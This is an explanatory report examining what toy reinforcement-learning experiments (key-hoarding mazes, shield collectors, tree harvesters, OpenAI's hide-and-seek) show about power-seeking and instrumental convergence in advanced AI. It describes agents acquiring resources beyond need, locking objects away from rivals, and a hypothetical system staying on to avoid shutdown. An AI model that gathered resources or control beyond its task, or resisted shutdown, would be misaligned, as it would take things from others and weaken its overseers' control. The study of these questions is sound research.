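# What toy environments can show about acquisitiveness in advanced AI

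## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

In AI research, acquisitiveness is a tendency to gain or keep resources, options or control beyond what the task requires. Researchers have seen something like it in toy environments, which are small, fully specified worlds that they build to train or test an agent, such as a grid of squares, a game or a physics simulation. Players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for instance, learned to seize boxes and ramps and lock them in place, although the scoring did not reward holding objects. People disagree about what such cases show about general systems, which handle many kinds of task in open settings, such as a language model that can browse the web and run code. This disagreement rests on another about where a desire for power comes from.

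### The anthropomorphism objection

One answer is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that a machine that never evolved has no reason to share it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in a Scientific American article, *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They take intelligence to be the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, whatever that goal is. Animals got their goals from natural selection. Our ancestors were often violent primates among whom cleverness helped win social rank, so we have come to equate cleverness with the urge to dominate. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

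LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance either, while the males of both species sometimes fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Their examples show that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but they can't show what a non-animal with a goal would do.

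The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument earlier. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of machine takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". A later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, addresses acquisitiveness more directly. Pinker writes that in humans, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", and he regards this combination as an accident of one species' history. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites LeCun, Zador and Pinker for the possibility that the worry comes entirely from anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them.

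Pinker also has an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. He responds to the fear that a system could be so good at one of its goals (his example is commandeering energy) that it sacrifices others, including human safety. He says this fear assumes AI will arrive faster than engineers can build precautions. In the later essay, he adds that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a system brilliant enough to do great harm should not do it by mistake.

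### Resources as a means

The opposing view is older than any of these texts. In the 2008 conference paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can behave harmfully even if no one programmed it to. Omohundro called the sources of such behavior "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot, which he presented in a talk in March 2008 and developed at more length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is, counts only games of chess won against good players. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and so would money, which buys chess books and tutors. A rational robot therefore adopts the subgoals of getting computing power and money, without needing an evolved instinct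 to acquire them. Because its utility function doesn't penalize crime, the robot in Omohundro's example breaks into computers and robs banks.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces this to the claim that if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources improve play, then the player should try to get more resources. The second premise, that more resources help, is factual, and for some tasks it is false. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, gains nothing from a second computer. The conclusion is about what the player should do. It becomes a prediction only for systems that reason their way to it, or that training has shaped to act as if they had.

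The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the idea in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom argues that these means would improve an agent's odds of reaching its goal across many goals and circumstances, and he concludes that many intelligent agents will likely pursue them.

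Bostrom is hard to accuse of anthropomorphism, since his paper opens with a warning against it. He dislikes the word "drive" for the same reason. He points out that most people file tax returns to avoid getting into trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to file. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is very nearly Pinker's premise. Pinker infers from it that a smart machine need not want anything in particular. Bostrom concludes that, because final goals could be anything, we should look at the means that most of them share.

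So LeCun and Zador's argument, as they state it, misses its target. It is a good reason to doubt that a machine would want power for its own sake, and it leaves untouched the possibility that a machine would want power for the sake of something else. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed much the same point on LeCun in a public exchange.)

Bostrom states several limits to the thesis. The value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them. An agent without easy ways of gathering or converting them may find that more is not worth the effort, and one that arrives late may find that rivals have already taken what there was. But he also imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck its count, if doing so didn't require giving up anything that mattered to it. How much an agent must give up to acquire resources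 therefore matters a great deal. In a toy environment the designer sets that amount, and a designer who leaves movable boxes within easy reach has set it close to zero.

### Agents with no ancestors

Most of the toy agents in this dispute learned by reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and score. The program that acts is the agent. At each moment it is in some state (where it stands, what it holds, what is around it) and takes one of the actions open to it, which leads to a new state. The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's situations or actions during training. The policy is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent chooses its actions. In the formal version that Turner and colleagues use, rewards attach to states, and the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected sum of all the rewards to come:

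$$V^{\pi}_{R}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t)$ is the reward for the state the agent is in after $t$ steps, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In most recent work the policy is a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training typically starts from random weights, so at first the agent moves aimlessly. When it occasionally reaches a reward by chance, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions leading up to the reward more likely. After enough repetitions, the agent's movements look purposeful.

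The simplest place to see this is a gridworld, where an agent moves one square at a time. Take a corridor of nine squares, with the agent in the middle, a coin at the left end and a gate at the right end. The only reward is one point for passing the gate, which opens only for an agent with the coin. Passing the gate also ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in the middle without the coin is twelve moves from its point (four to the coin and eight to the gate), so its position is worth $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28, under the best policy. An agent on the same square with the coin is four moves away, so its position is worth $0.9^{4}$, or about 0.66. Having the coin more than doubles the value of the position, although the coin itself earns no reward. An agent that learns this task well will go for the coin every time.

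That is not yet acquisitiveness, because the task requires the coin. Suppose we add a second coin that opens nothing, in an alcove beside the agent's path to the gate. Stepping in and out takes two moves and lowers the value from 0.66 to $0.9^{6}$, about 0.53. An agent that took this coin anyway would be acquisitive, and we would want to know why training had produced this habit.

An agent of this sort looks like a good test of the anthropomorphism objection. Its weights start out random, so it inherits nothing from ancestors that went hungry or competed. If it still comes to hoard objects or keep others away from them, such behavior does not require an evolved drive. A language model would be a worse test because it learns from human writing, and any acquisitiveness it shows might come from the evolved drives of the people who wrote the text.

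A defender of the objection can reply that training is itself a kind of selection, because it keeps whatever scores well. The likeness is closest in self-play, in which agents improve by competing against copies or earlier versions of themselves, and Pinker blames human acquisitiveness on "an inherently competitive process". On this reading, the hide-and-seek players went through a quick evolution of their own. The reply has some force, and it makes agents trained alone the cleaner test. But it weakens LeCun and Zador's argument. They offered the fact that AI systems skip natural selection as a reassurance, and it is much less reassuring if ordinary training can have the same effect. Evolutionary reasoning about AI can also raise concerns. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, think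 AI that can evolve might pose risks long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose some toy agent does grab more than it needs. How much would that support? An early commentary on Omohundro, *AI prediction case study 5*, already distinguished a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with his drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. It found strong support in his paper for "could" and thought that "very likely would" needed further assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cuts more finely. He notices that Bostrom's definition runs together a statement about what would help agents and a statement about what agents will do, and he adds a third about how far they will go. With the direct answer to LeCun and Zador placed in front, this gives four claims:

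- *No Evolved Drive*: acquisitive behavior can arise in an agent that has no evolved drive toward it.
- *Goal Realization*: some things, power among them, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

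Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank to explain the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank. Money is useful to both, but they differ in what else they value. Omohundro would probably not object to this, since he expects the drives he describes to do harm if designers fail to counter them with "prosocial terms" in the utility function. He and Thorstad disagree about whether the systems people actually build will have anything like Thorstad's scruples, and how much those scruples will weigh when the gains are large. Pinker's remark about conflicting goals is also relevant here.

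Catastrophic Goal Pursuit differs from Goal Pursuit in degree. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a mild pursuit of money. Few people seek great power when doing so would seriously harm others, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity, partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing. An agent could therefore act as Goal Pursuit predicts every day without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

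These claims call for different kinds of evidence. A single agent with a single reward function can establish No Evolved Drive. Goal Realization covers many goals, but it concerns usefulness rather than behavior, so calculation can support it without any training. The corridor does this on a very small scale for its single goal. The theorems of Turner and colleagues also bear on Goal Realization, and Thorstad denies that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit follows from them. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, used decision theory to test the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposing that an agent's desires are random. He found a bias toward preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another toward choices that leave less to chance. These biases do not amount to a general tendency to acquire resources.

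Goal Pursuit needs evidence about what many different agents do, but the typical toy agent has a single source of reward and nothing to weigh against it. It is built like Omohundro's chess robot, so the experiment starts from the assumption that Thorstad disputes. A gridworld with rewards for several conflicting things would be more informative, though still very different from a person deciding whether to rob a bank.

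In this report, pessimists take the toy cases as proof that optimization alone produces control-seeking, and expect the same of advanced AI. Skeptics accept that the toy agents did what their trainers report, but think such agents are too narrow and brittle to tell us much about general systems. The labels refer only to positions on this inference from toy agents to advanced AI, not to camps of people or general attitudes to AI. Skeptics can still worry about other harms from AI, as LeCun and Zador do about weapons and lost jobs. They can also fully accept Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, because he argued for it without appealing to any trained agent.

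## Kinds of acquisitive behaviour and how to tell them apart

A gridworld agent that picks up a key may need that key, may be better off with it, or may pick up every key it passes. A recording looks the same in each case. We have to know why an agent hoards before we can argue about what its hoarding means for advanced AI.

### Four kinds of acquisition

*Required use* means taking something the agent needs to complete its task. The agent that fetched a coin to open its gate is an example.

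*Instrumental acquisition* means acquiring something because it helps reach a further goal, and stopping when it no longer helps. The agent could manage without the item but is better off with it, even after the effort of fetching it. For example, an agent might pick up a spare key in a world where keys sometimes break.

*Intrinsic acquisition* means acquiring something even when it serves no further goal. An agent that stepped into the alcove for the useless second coin would be doing this. The definition requires only that the acquiring doesn't depend on any use, so it covers mindless habit as well as the fondness for coins that the name suggests.

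*Acquisition against instructions or at others' expense* means taking something when the agent's instructions forbid it or when doing so leaves someone else worse off, such as taking the only key to another player's door. This kind is defined by permission and harm, not motive, so it can overlap with the others. For example, an agent may break a rule to get exactly what its task requires. An agent alone in a maze with only a reward function has no instructions to break and no one else to harm, so the solitary agents discussed below could not have shown this kind of behavior.

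### The usefulness test

Instrumental and intrinsic acquisition produce different behaviour when an item is still available but no longer useful. A usefulness test removes the benefit of acquiring an item, changes nothing else, and checks whether the agent stops acquiring it.

A gridworld might have a hall and three locked rooms, each holding a gem worth one point. Eight keys lie in the hall, each a short detour from the agent's path, and the agent can't go back for more once it leaves. A key opens one door and then disappears, but it has a one in five chance of snapping in the lock instead. The agent needs at least three keys to collect all three gems, but with exactly three it opens every door only 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). A fourth key raises this to 82%, so a spare is probably worth the detour. An eighth key adds less than half a percentage point.

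The experimenter trains an agent in this world, stops the training, and counts the keys the agent takes over many runs. The experimenter then removes the doors, leaving the doorways open, and counts again. The gems are still worth a point each and the keys are in the same places, but a key now does nothing. To include the fourth kind of acquisition, suppose also that two of the eight keys are red and the agent's instructions forbid taking them.

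| Agent | Keys taken with doors | Keys taken without doors | What the observer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what the task requires | 3 | 0 | The keys were a means, and the agent took no surplus |
| Acquires instrumentally | 4 or 5 | 0 | The surplus was insurance |
| Acquires intrinsically | 8 | 8 | The collecting does not depend on use |
| Takes forbidden keys | Some red | None, or still some red | The agent broke the rule, and the second count shows only whether it did so for use |

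The observer should check the second count in two ways. The first is whether the agent still reaches the gems, because an agent that stops doing that as well as taking keys may just be lost. The second is how the count compares with a random agent's, rather than with zero, because an agent moving at random steps on some keys by accident. The test also can't separate the first two rows, since both agents stop taking keys. To tell them apart, the observer needs the first count and the number of keys the task requires. To study rule-breaking, the experimenter would keep the doors and vary the rule.

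An agent that stops taking keys when the doors are removed, but still collects gems, was taking the keys to open doors. If it keeps taking keys, its reward function may be rewarding them by mistake. Or the reward function may be fine, and the agent never learned to leave useless keys alone because it never encountered any in training. More training without the doors should help distinguish these explanations. The habit should fade if only gems are rewarded, since each detour for a key delays the reward, but grow stronger if keys are rewarded too.

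The test works only if the experimenter can really remove the benefit. That is easy with doors. It would be hard with Bostrom's paperclip agent, which can always use a little more certainty about its count. (Researchers have since tried a version on language models, in which extra access is permitted but useless.)

### The agent that collected too many keys

The best-known real case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used a maze adapted from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates new levels automatically. The maze contains keys and chests, and the agent picks up any key it reaches. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

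The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then was tested, without further training, on levels with twice as many keys as chests. Although it could use only half the keys in the test, it routinely went after all of them before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its apparent aim as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They describe the pattern in words and chart the average reward, but they don't give a count of surplus keys.

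The training levels explain much of this behaviour, because they had so many chests that every key was worth collecting. An agent that collected every key and an agent that collected only the keys it could use would have behaved identically and earned the same reward, so training did not favour the second. Keys also turn up earlier and more often than opened chests, which may make "get keys" the easier goal to learn.

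Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. In a new setting, the agent still acts capably, as the key collector did in navigating the maze, but it earns little reward because it appears to be optimizing something other than the reward function it trained on. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent bumps into walls or gets stuck.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how many levels with surplus keys were needed to prevent the habit. They built their own version of the environment, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the others, and varied the mixture. Under standard training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys. In a simpler maze, where the agent had to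 learn to look for cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, about 1% was enough.

They also prove a result that explains why a few corrective levels may not be enough. Let scores on each level run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels with surplus keys. An agent that always hoards loses at most one point on each of those levels and does as well as possible on the rest, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can end in any policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end in the policy that always hoards.

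Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training method that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains on those. When they gave the method the exact best score for each level, it was robust at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best score from past play, one version did worse than standard training in the keys maze, because agents rarely stumbled on a high score where chests were scarce. Whether optimization produced key hoarding therefore depended on which levels the agents trained on, and searching for the levels where they fell furthest short could remove it.

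### Shields and trees

The keys maze is only a partial usefulness test, since some of the keys still had a use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) has a cleaner one. Its agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Shields never earn points themselves.

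Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. They then ran these agents for 200 steps. In the longer runs, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were no longer useful, but they kept collecting shields and missed apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps collected shields at about the rate of a random agent once the monsters were gone.

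This comes close to the last step of the invented experiment, but the result doesn't fit the table as neatly. The short-trained agents did shift somewhat toward apples, so their collecting depended only partly on use. The timing had also changed, since these agents were far past the 25 steps they had trained on. A strict test would remove the monsters at the first step.

Shah and colleagues also trained a tree-harvesting agent, which people often mention alongside the key collector. It earns a point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that holds up to ten trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is

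$$r=\max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of trees left, $n_{\max}=10$, $r_{\max}=0.3$ and $r_{\min}=10^{-6}$. With nine trees standing, the chance is about 29%. With one, it is still about 9%. With none, it is one in a million. The best policy is to leave some trees alone.

The agent learns continuously and is never reset. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped down a tree, so getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It became good enough to clear the whole grid in most of the 256 copies of the world that Shah and colleagues ran, and then it received almost no reward for a long time. By the end it had learned to hold back, chopping freely only when at least seven trees were standing, and the grid usually held between six and nine.

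This is acquisitiveness only in a loose sense. Chopping trees is the task, and each tree gives reward, so the agent was not accumulating a means to something else. It chopped too fast and ruined its own source of reward. Thorstad cites it as an agent that caused deforestation in novel environments. That description leaves out the most interesting part, which is that the agent was in the same world throughout, changed that world by its own chopping, and recovered because the reward function was right and it could keep learning. Recovery also depended on trees being able to grow back. When Shah and colleagues set $r_{\min}$ to zero, the agent cut down the last tree and had nothing left to learn from.

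### Means learned as ends

In all these cases the policy went wrong even though the reward function was right. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study cases where the reward function itself is wrong. Designers often can't write down what they want, so they show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. But people prefer clips in which things are going well. If someone favors a clip where the agent has nearly reached the treasure, the fitted function may award points for being near the treasure.

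Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the value of a state, here meaning how much better than average the future looks from there under the best policy. A learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates the two if there are numbers $c>0$, $k$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (with $\beta$ above 0) such that

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

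The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, and $c$ and $k$ allow for a change of scale. They show that even a small $\beta$ can be disastrous, using a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. At each step there, it can try to move to an intermediate state, and succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the intermediate state it loses one point per step, and it can stay as long as it likes. It can then move to the goal, which gives $M$ points and returns it to the common state.

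If $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full round lasts about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it awards 5 points for the intermediate state. By that function, going round earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, this happens once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They suggest that a world is vulnerable when the agent can't reach the goal often but can visit a promising but unrewarding state as often as it likes.

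The proof covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings. Their main real example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave points for being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely and never got the key. The same mistake would produce a hoarder if people had preferred clips of an agent with many keys.

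Ibarz and colleagues found persistent behavior of this kind only when they froze the human feedback. While people kept judging new clips, they could correct the reward function. The ladder agent needed a different reward function, not the additional training that the tree harvester needed. Without correction, more training would make the ladder agent's behavior worse, because it was already doing what its reward function rewarded.

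### Habit or strategy

The pessimist's argument, as Omohundro and Bostrom set it up, is about acquiring resources as a strategy. If the chess robot is told that extra computing power no longer helps, it should stop acquiring it. An agent that keeps collecting keys it can't use is not reasoning like the chess robot, or at least not reasoning well, so it supports the thesis of instrumental convergence less than it first appears to. The agents that the thesis describes would stop acquiring in a usefulness test, which would make them look reassuring.

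The difference affects what we should expect an agent to do. A strategic agent should go after whatever is useful, including things it has never seen before, and look for another route if someone blocks the first, while an agent acting from habit stays closer to the objects it trained on. Nothing in the keys maze suggests that the agent would have started hoarding chests, or anything else, if that had been the better plan.

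An agent that hoards keys out of habit, with no plan for using them, still keeps them from anyone else who needs them. Langosco and colleagues argue that misdirected competence is more dangerous than incompetence, since an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about very bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. They also compare this kind of failure with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced creatures that care about food and love.

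Marklund and colleagues describe a stranger, hypothetical case in which people want a system to shut down, and its learned reward function gives points for steps toward shutting down. The system might then stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. An agent might therefore preserve itself without the usual strategic reason.

Thorstad replies that the known examples fall far short of the misgeneralization a catastrophe would require, and that many rely on very simple systems. He expects the failures to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of situations. He says any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, and when he suggested doing so to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it rejected the idea as counterproductive. But a model that can explain why hoarding is a mistake might still hoard. The toy results partly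 support his point about broader training, since longer episodes corrected the shield collectors and a mixture of levels corrected the key collectors. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which situation was missing. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves some features of the world fixed, and that designers will struggle to anticipate all the ones that matter.

### What "seeking" describes

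So far, this report has described these agents as if they had goals. Shah and colleagues consider an agent's behavior consistent with a goal if we can view the agent as performing that task well in that setting. The agent needn't represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals can fit the same behavior, as "collect keys" and "open chests" both did in training.

Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing a goal, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, the agent counts as goal-directed. On a 20-by-20 grid, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they happened on a memorized route. But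 the researchers had generated these paths themselves to imitate trained agents. They did not run the calculation on the key collector, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

Another of their experiments shows that it can be hard to say what an agent is seeking. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

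The key collector occasionally headed for the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. "It seeks keys" summarises most of this agent's behaviour well and correctly predicts that the agent will put off opening a chest to get another key, but it doesn't predict that the agent will try to pick up keys it already has. "It moves toward things on the screen that look like keys" predicts both behaviours.

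## What trained agents did in hide-and-seek and in resource games

The key collector was alone in its maze, so no other agent lost anything when it took keys it couldn't use. When agents share a world, holding an object can also keep it from another agent. The best-known case is in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), for which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. Two years earlier, researchers at DeepMind had made agents compete for apples. Agents in each of these games learned to shut rivals out, although they got no points for doing so.

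### Hide-and-seek

The game takes place in a physics simulation. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a floor with walls, boxes and two ramps, and the layout changes from game to game. Some of the boxes are long enough to close a doorway. Agents can grab and drag objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

At each step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the reverse. In the first 40% of each game, called the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. The only other term in the reward function is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents get no reward for touching, moving or locking objects.

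Both teams start from random weights and learn by self-play. When one team finds a strategy that works, the other starts to lose, and its training then favors whatever counters that strategy. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, because the players keep setting each other harder problems without anyone having to design them. They identified six stages:

| Stage | Games played by then | What the agents did |
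|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early on | Hiders fled and seekers pursued them |
| Shelter building | About 25 million | Hiders moved boxes together or into doorways and locked them, forming a shelter |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers pushed a ramp against the shelter and climbed over the wall |
| Ramp defense | About 110 million | Hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and locked them there |
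| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter |
| Surf defense | Later still | Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter |

Box surfing works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent move a box it is holding even while standing on it, so a seeker who gets onto a box can steer it across the floor. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defense to be the last stage. OpenAI later wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies its agents found.

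### Which behaviors took control

Running, climbing and surfing are ways of using the world to see or avoid being seen. A seeker can use a ramp whether or not others can use it too. Shelter building is closer to acquisitiveness, since the hiders lock the boxes so that the seekers can't pull them away. But the boxes serve as walls, and walls offer little protection if an opponent can move them, so I would count locking them as use too, though of an unusually secure kind.

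Locking the ramps is different because the hiders don't climb the ramps they drag away. A ramp at the edge of the floor helps them only because the seekers can't bring it to the shelter. The same is true of any box the hiders lock but don't build with. In both defenses, one team takes an object out of the other team's reach, which is what taking control at others' expense means here.

It is less clear that the hiders took more than their task required. Suppose a game lasts 240 steps, of which 144 count. Hiders who stay out of sight throughout score 144. If the seekers get over the wall 44 steps into the scored part and keep the hiders in view for the remaining 100, the hiders score 44 − 100, or −56. When seekers can climb, hiders almost have to lock the ramps to hide at all. So although the hiders clearly took control of objects, they are a weaker example of acquisitiveness.

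The order of the stages is also evidence about why the hiders locked the ramps. They could have done so from the first game, but Baker and colleagues saw ramp defense emerge only after the seekers had learned to climb, and then within about 10 million games. That is what we would expect if the hiders locked ramps because it helped, and it sets them apart from the key collector. A full usefulness test would also put trained hiders in a game where seekers can't climb, and check whether they still haul the ramps away. They might, because a habit built up over hundreds of millions of training games may persist after it stops being useful.

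As with Bostrom's paperclip agent, how much a hider gives up to acquire an object matters. During the preparation phase, the seekers stand still and nobody scores, so a hider gives up only time by dragging a ramp across the floor.

### What the result depended on

Baker and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine an agent's starting weights and the layouts it encounters. Three runs are enough to show that the sequence was not a fluke, but too few to estimate how often training would fail to produce it.

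The agents went through the stages only with a large enough batch size, which is the amount of experience the training algorithm collects before each adjustment of the weights. Runs with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never converged, even though they used the same reward function as the runs with larger batches. So the reward function did not guarantee that agents would learn to lock ramps, and a researcher with a smaller computing budget might have concluded that hide-and-seek teaches agents very little about objects.

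Baker and colleagues also found that fewer stages emerged when they randomized the environment less. In some of these runs, the agents learned simpler strategies, such as hiders running away with a box as a movable shield. Other seemingly minor design choices affected how long learning took. The agents needed far more games when each had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team.

In these results, ramp defense required more than the pessimist's "optimization alone". It needed an opponent that could climb, a lock that opponents couldn't undo, varied layouts and a lot of computing power. A pessimist can fairly answer that developers of advanced AI also use varied training and enormous amounts of computing power, so the need for those two conditions is not very reassuring.

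Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned skills they could use elsewhere. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek, trained them further on five new tasks, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had first trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The tasks were:

- counting objects as they moved out of view
- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
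- locking several boxes in an order that the agent had to discover
- moving boxes onto marked spots
- building a shelter around an object

Pretraining on hide-and-seek helped modestly on three of the five tasks: the two locking tasks and the marked-spots task. On counting, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than those pretrained on unfamiliar situations. On shelter building, they reached the same level as agents that started from scratch, but slightly more slowly.

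The shelter result is the odd one, because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled with the game in which they learned them, which made the skills hard to adapt. They think the gains on the other tasks came from a better ability to perceive the scene, rather than from reusing a skill such as wall building. (What this implies for general systems is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

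### The same game with a pretrained agent

In October 2026, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues) returned to hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already learned about ramps, walls and hiding from its training data. The model received realistic first-person images, which a video model generated from the simulator's bare geometry, whereas Baker and colleagues' agents had received the positions of objects directly. It acted by writing short Python programs.

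The new game had one hider and one seeker. The hider arranged the scene, and then the seeker took its turn. After each round of five games, the hider and seeker each reviewed their own programs and the images they had seen, worked out what had gone wrong, and added notes to their own "playbooks" to read in the next round. The playbooks started empty. All the learning Chi and colleagues describe was in these notes, whereas the 2019 agents learned through changes to their weights.

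By round 4 the hider was building a shelter from panels, and by round 10 the seeker was using a ramp to cross a wall. At five games a round, the shelter took at most 20 games to appear and the ramp use at most 50, compared with about 25 million and 100 million in 2019. In one game the seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

*AgentGarten* presents the comparison in its abstract as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but the body of the paper warns against reading the numbers as a direct ratio of efficiency. The 2019 agents had to discover from scratch that ramps can be climbed. GPT-6 Astra started with that knowledge and had to learn how to climb them using the controls and images it was given. Its training data may even have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which people have discussed widely online.

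Chi and colleagues show that a capable model can learn the game's basic tool use in a few dozen games, so such behavior does not always require hundreds of millions of games. But the new study is not a replication, because it changed the player, how the player learned, what it could see and the rules of the game. It also describes only one recorded run. It reports shelters and ramp crossings, but no hider that locked away ramps or boxes, which is the behavior that matters most here. Even if a hider had done so, the study would be a weaker test of the anthropomorphism objection, because its player learned from human writing.

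### Gathering

In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is always the other's loss, but in the game Gathering, two agents can both do well. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built it as a gridworld with apples. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits disappears from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

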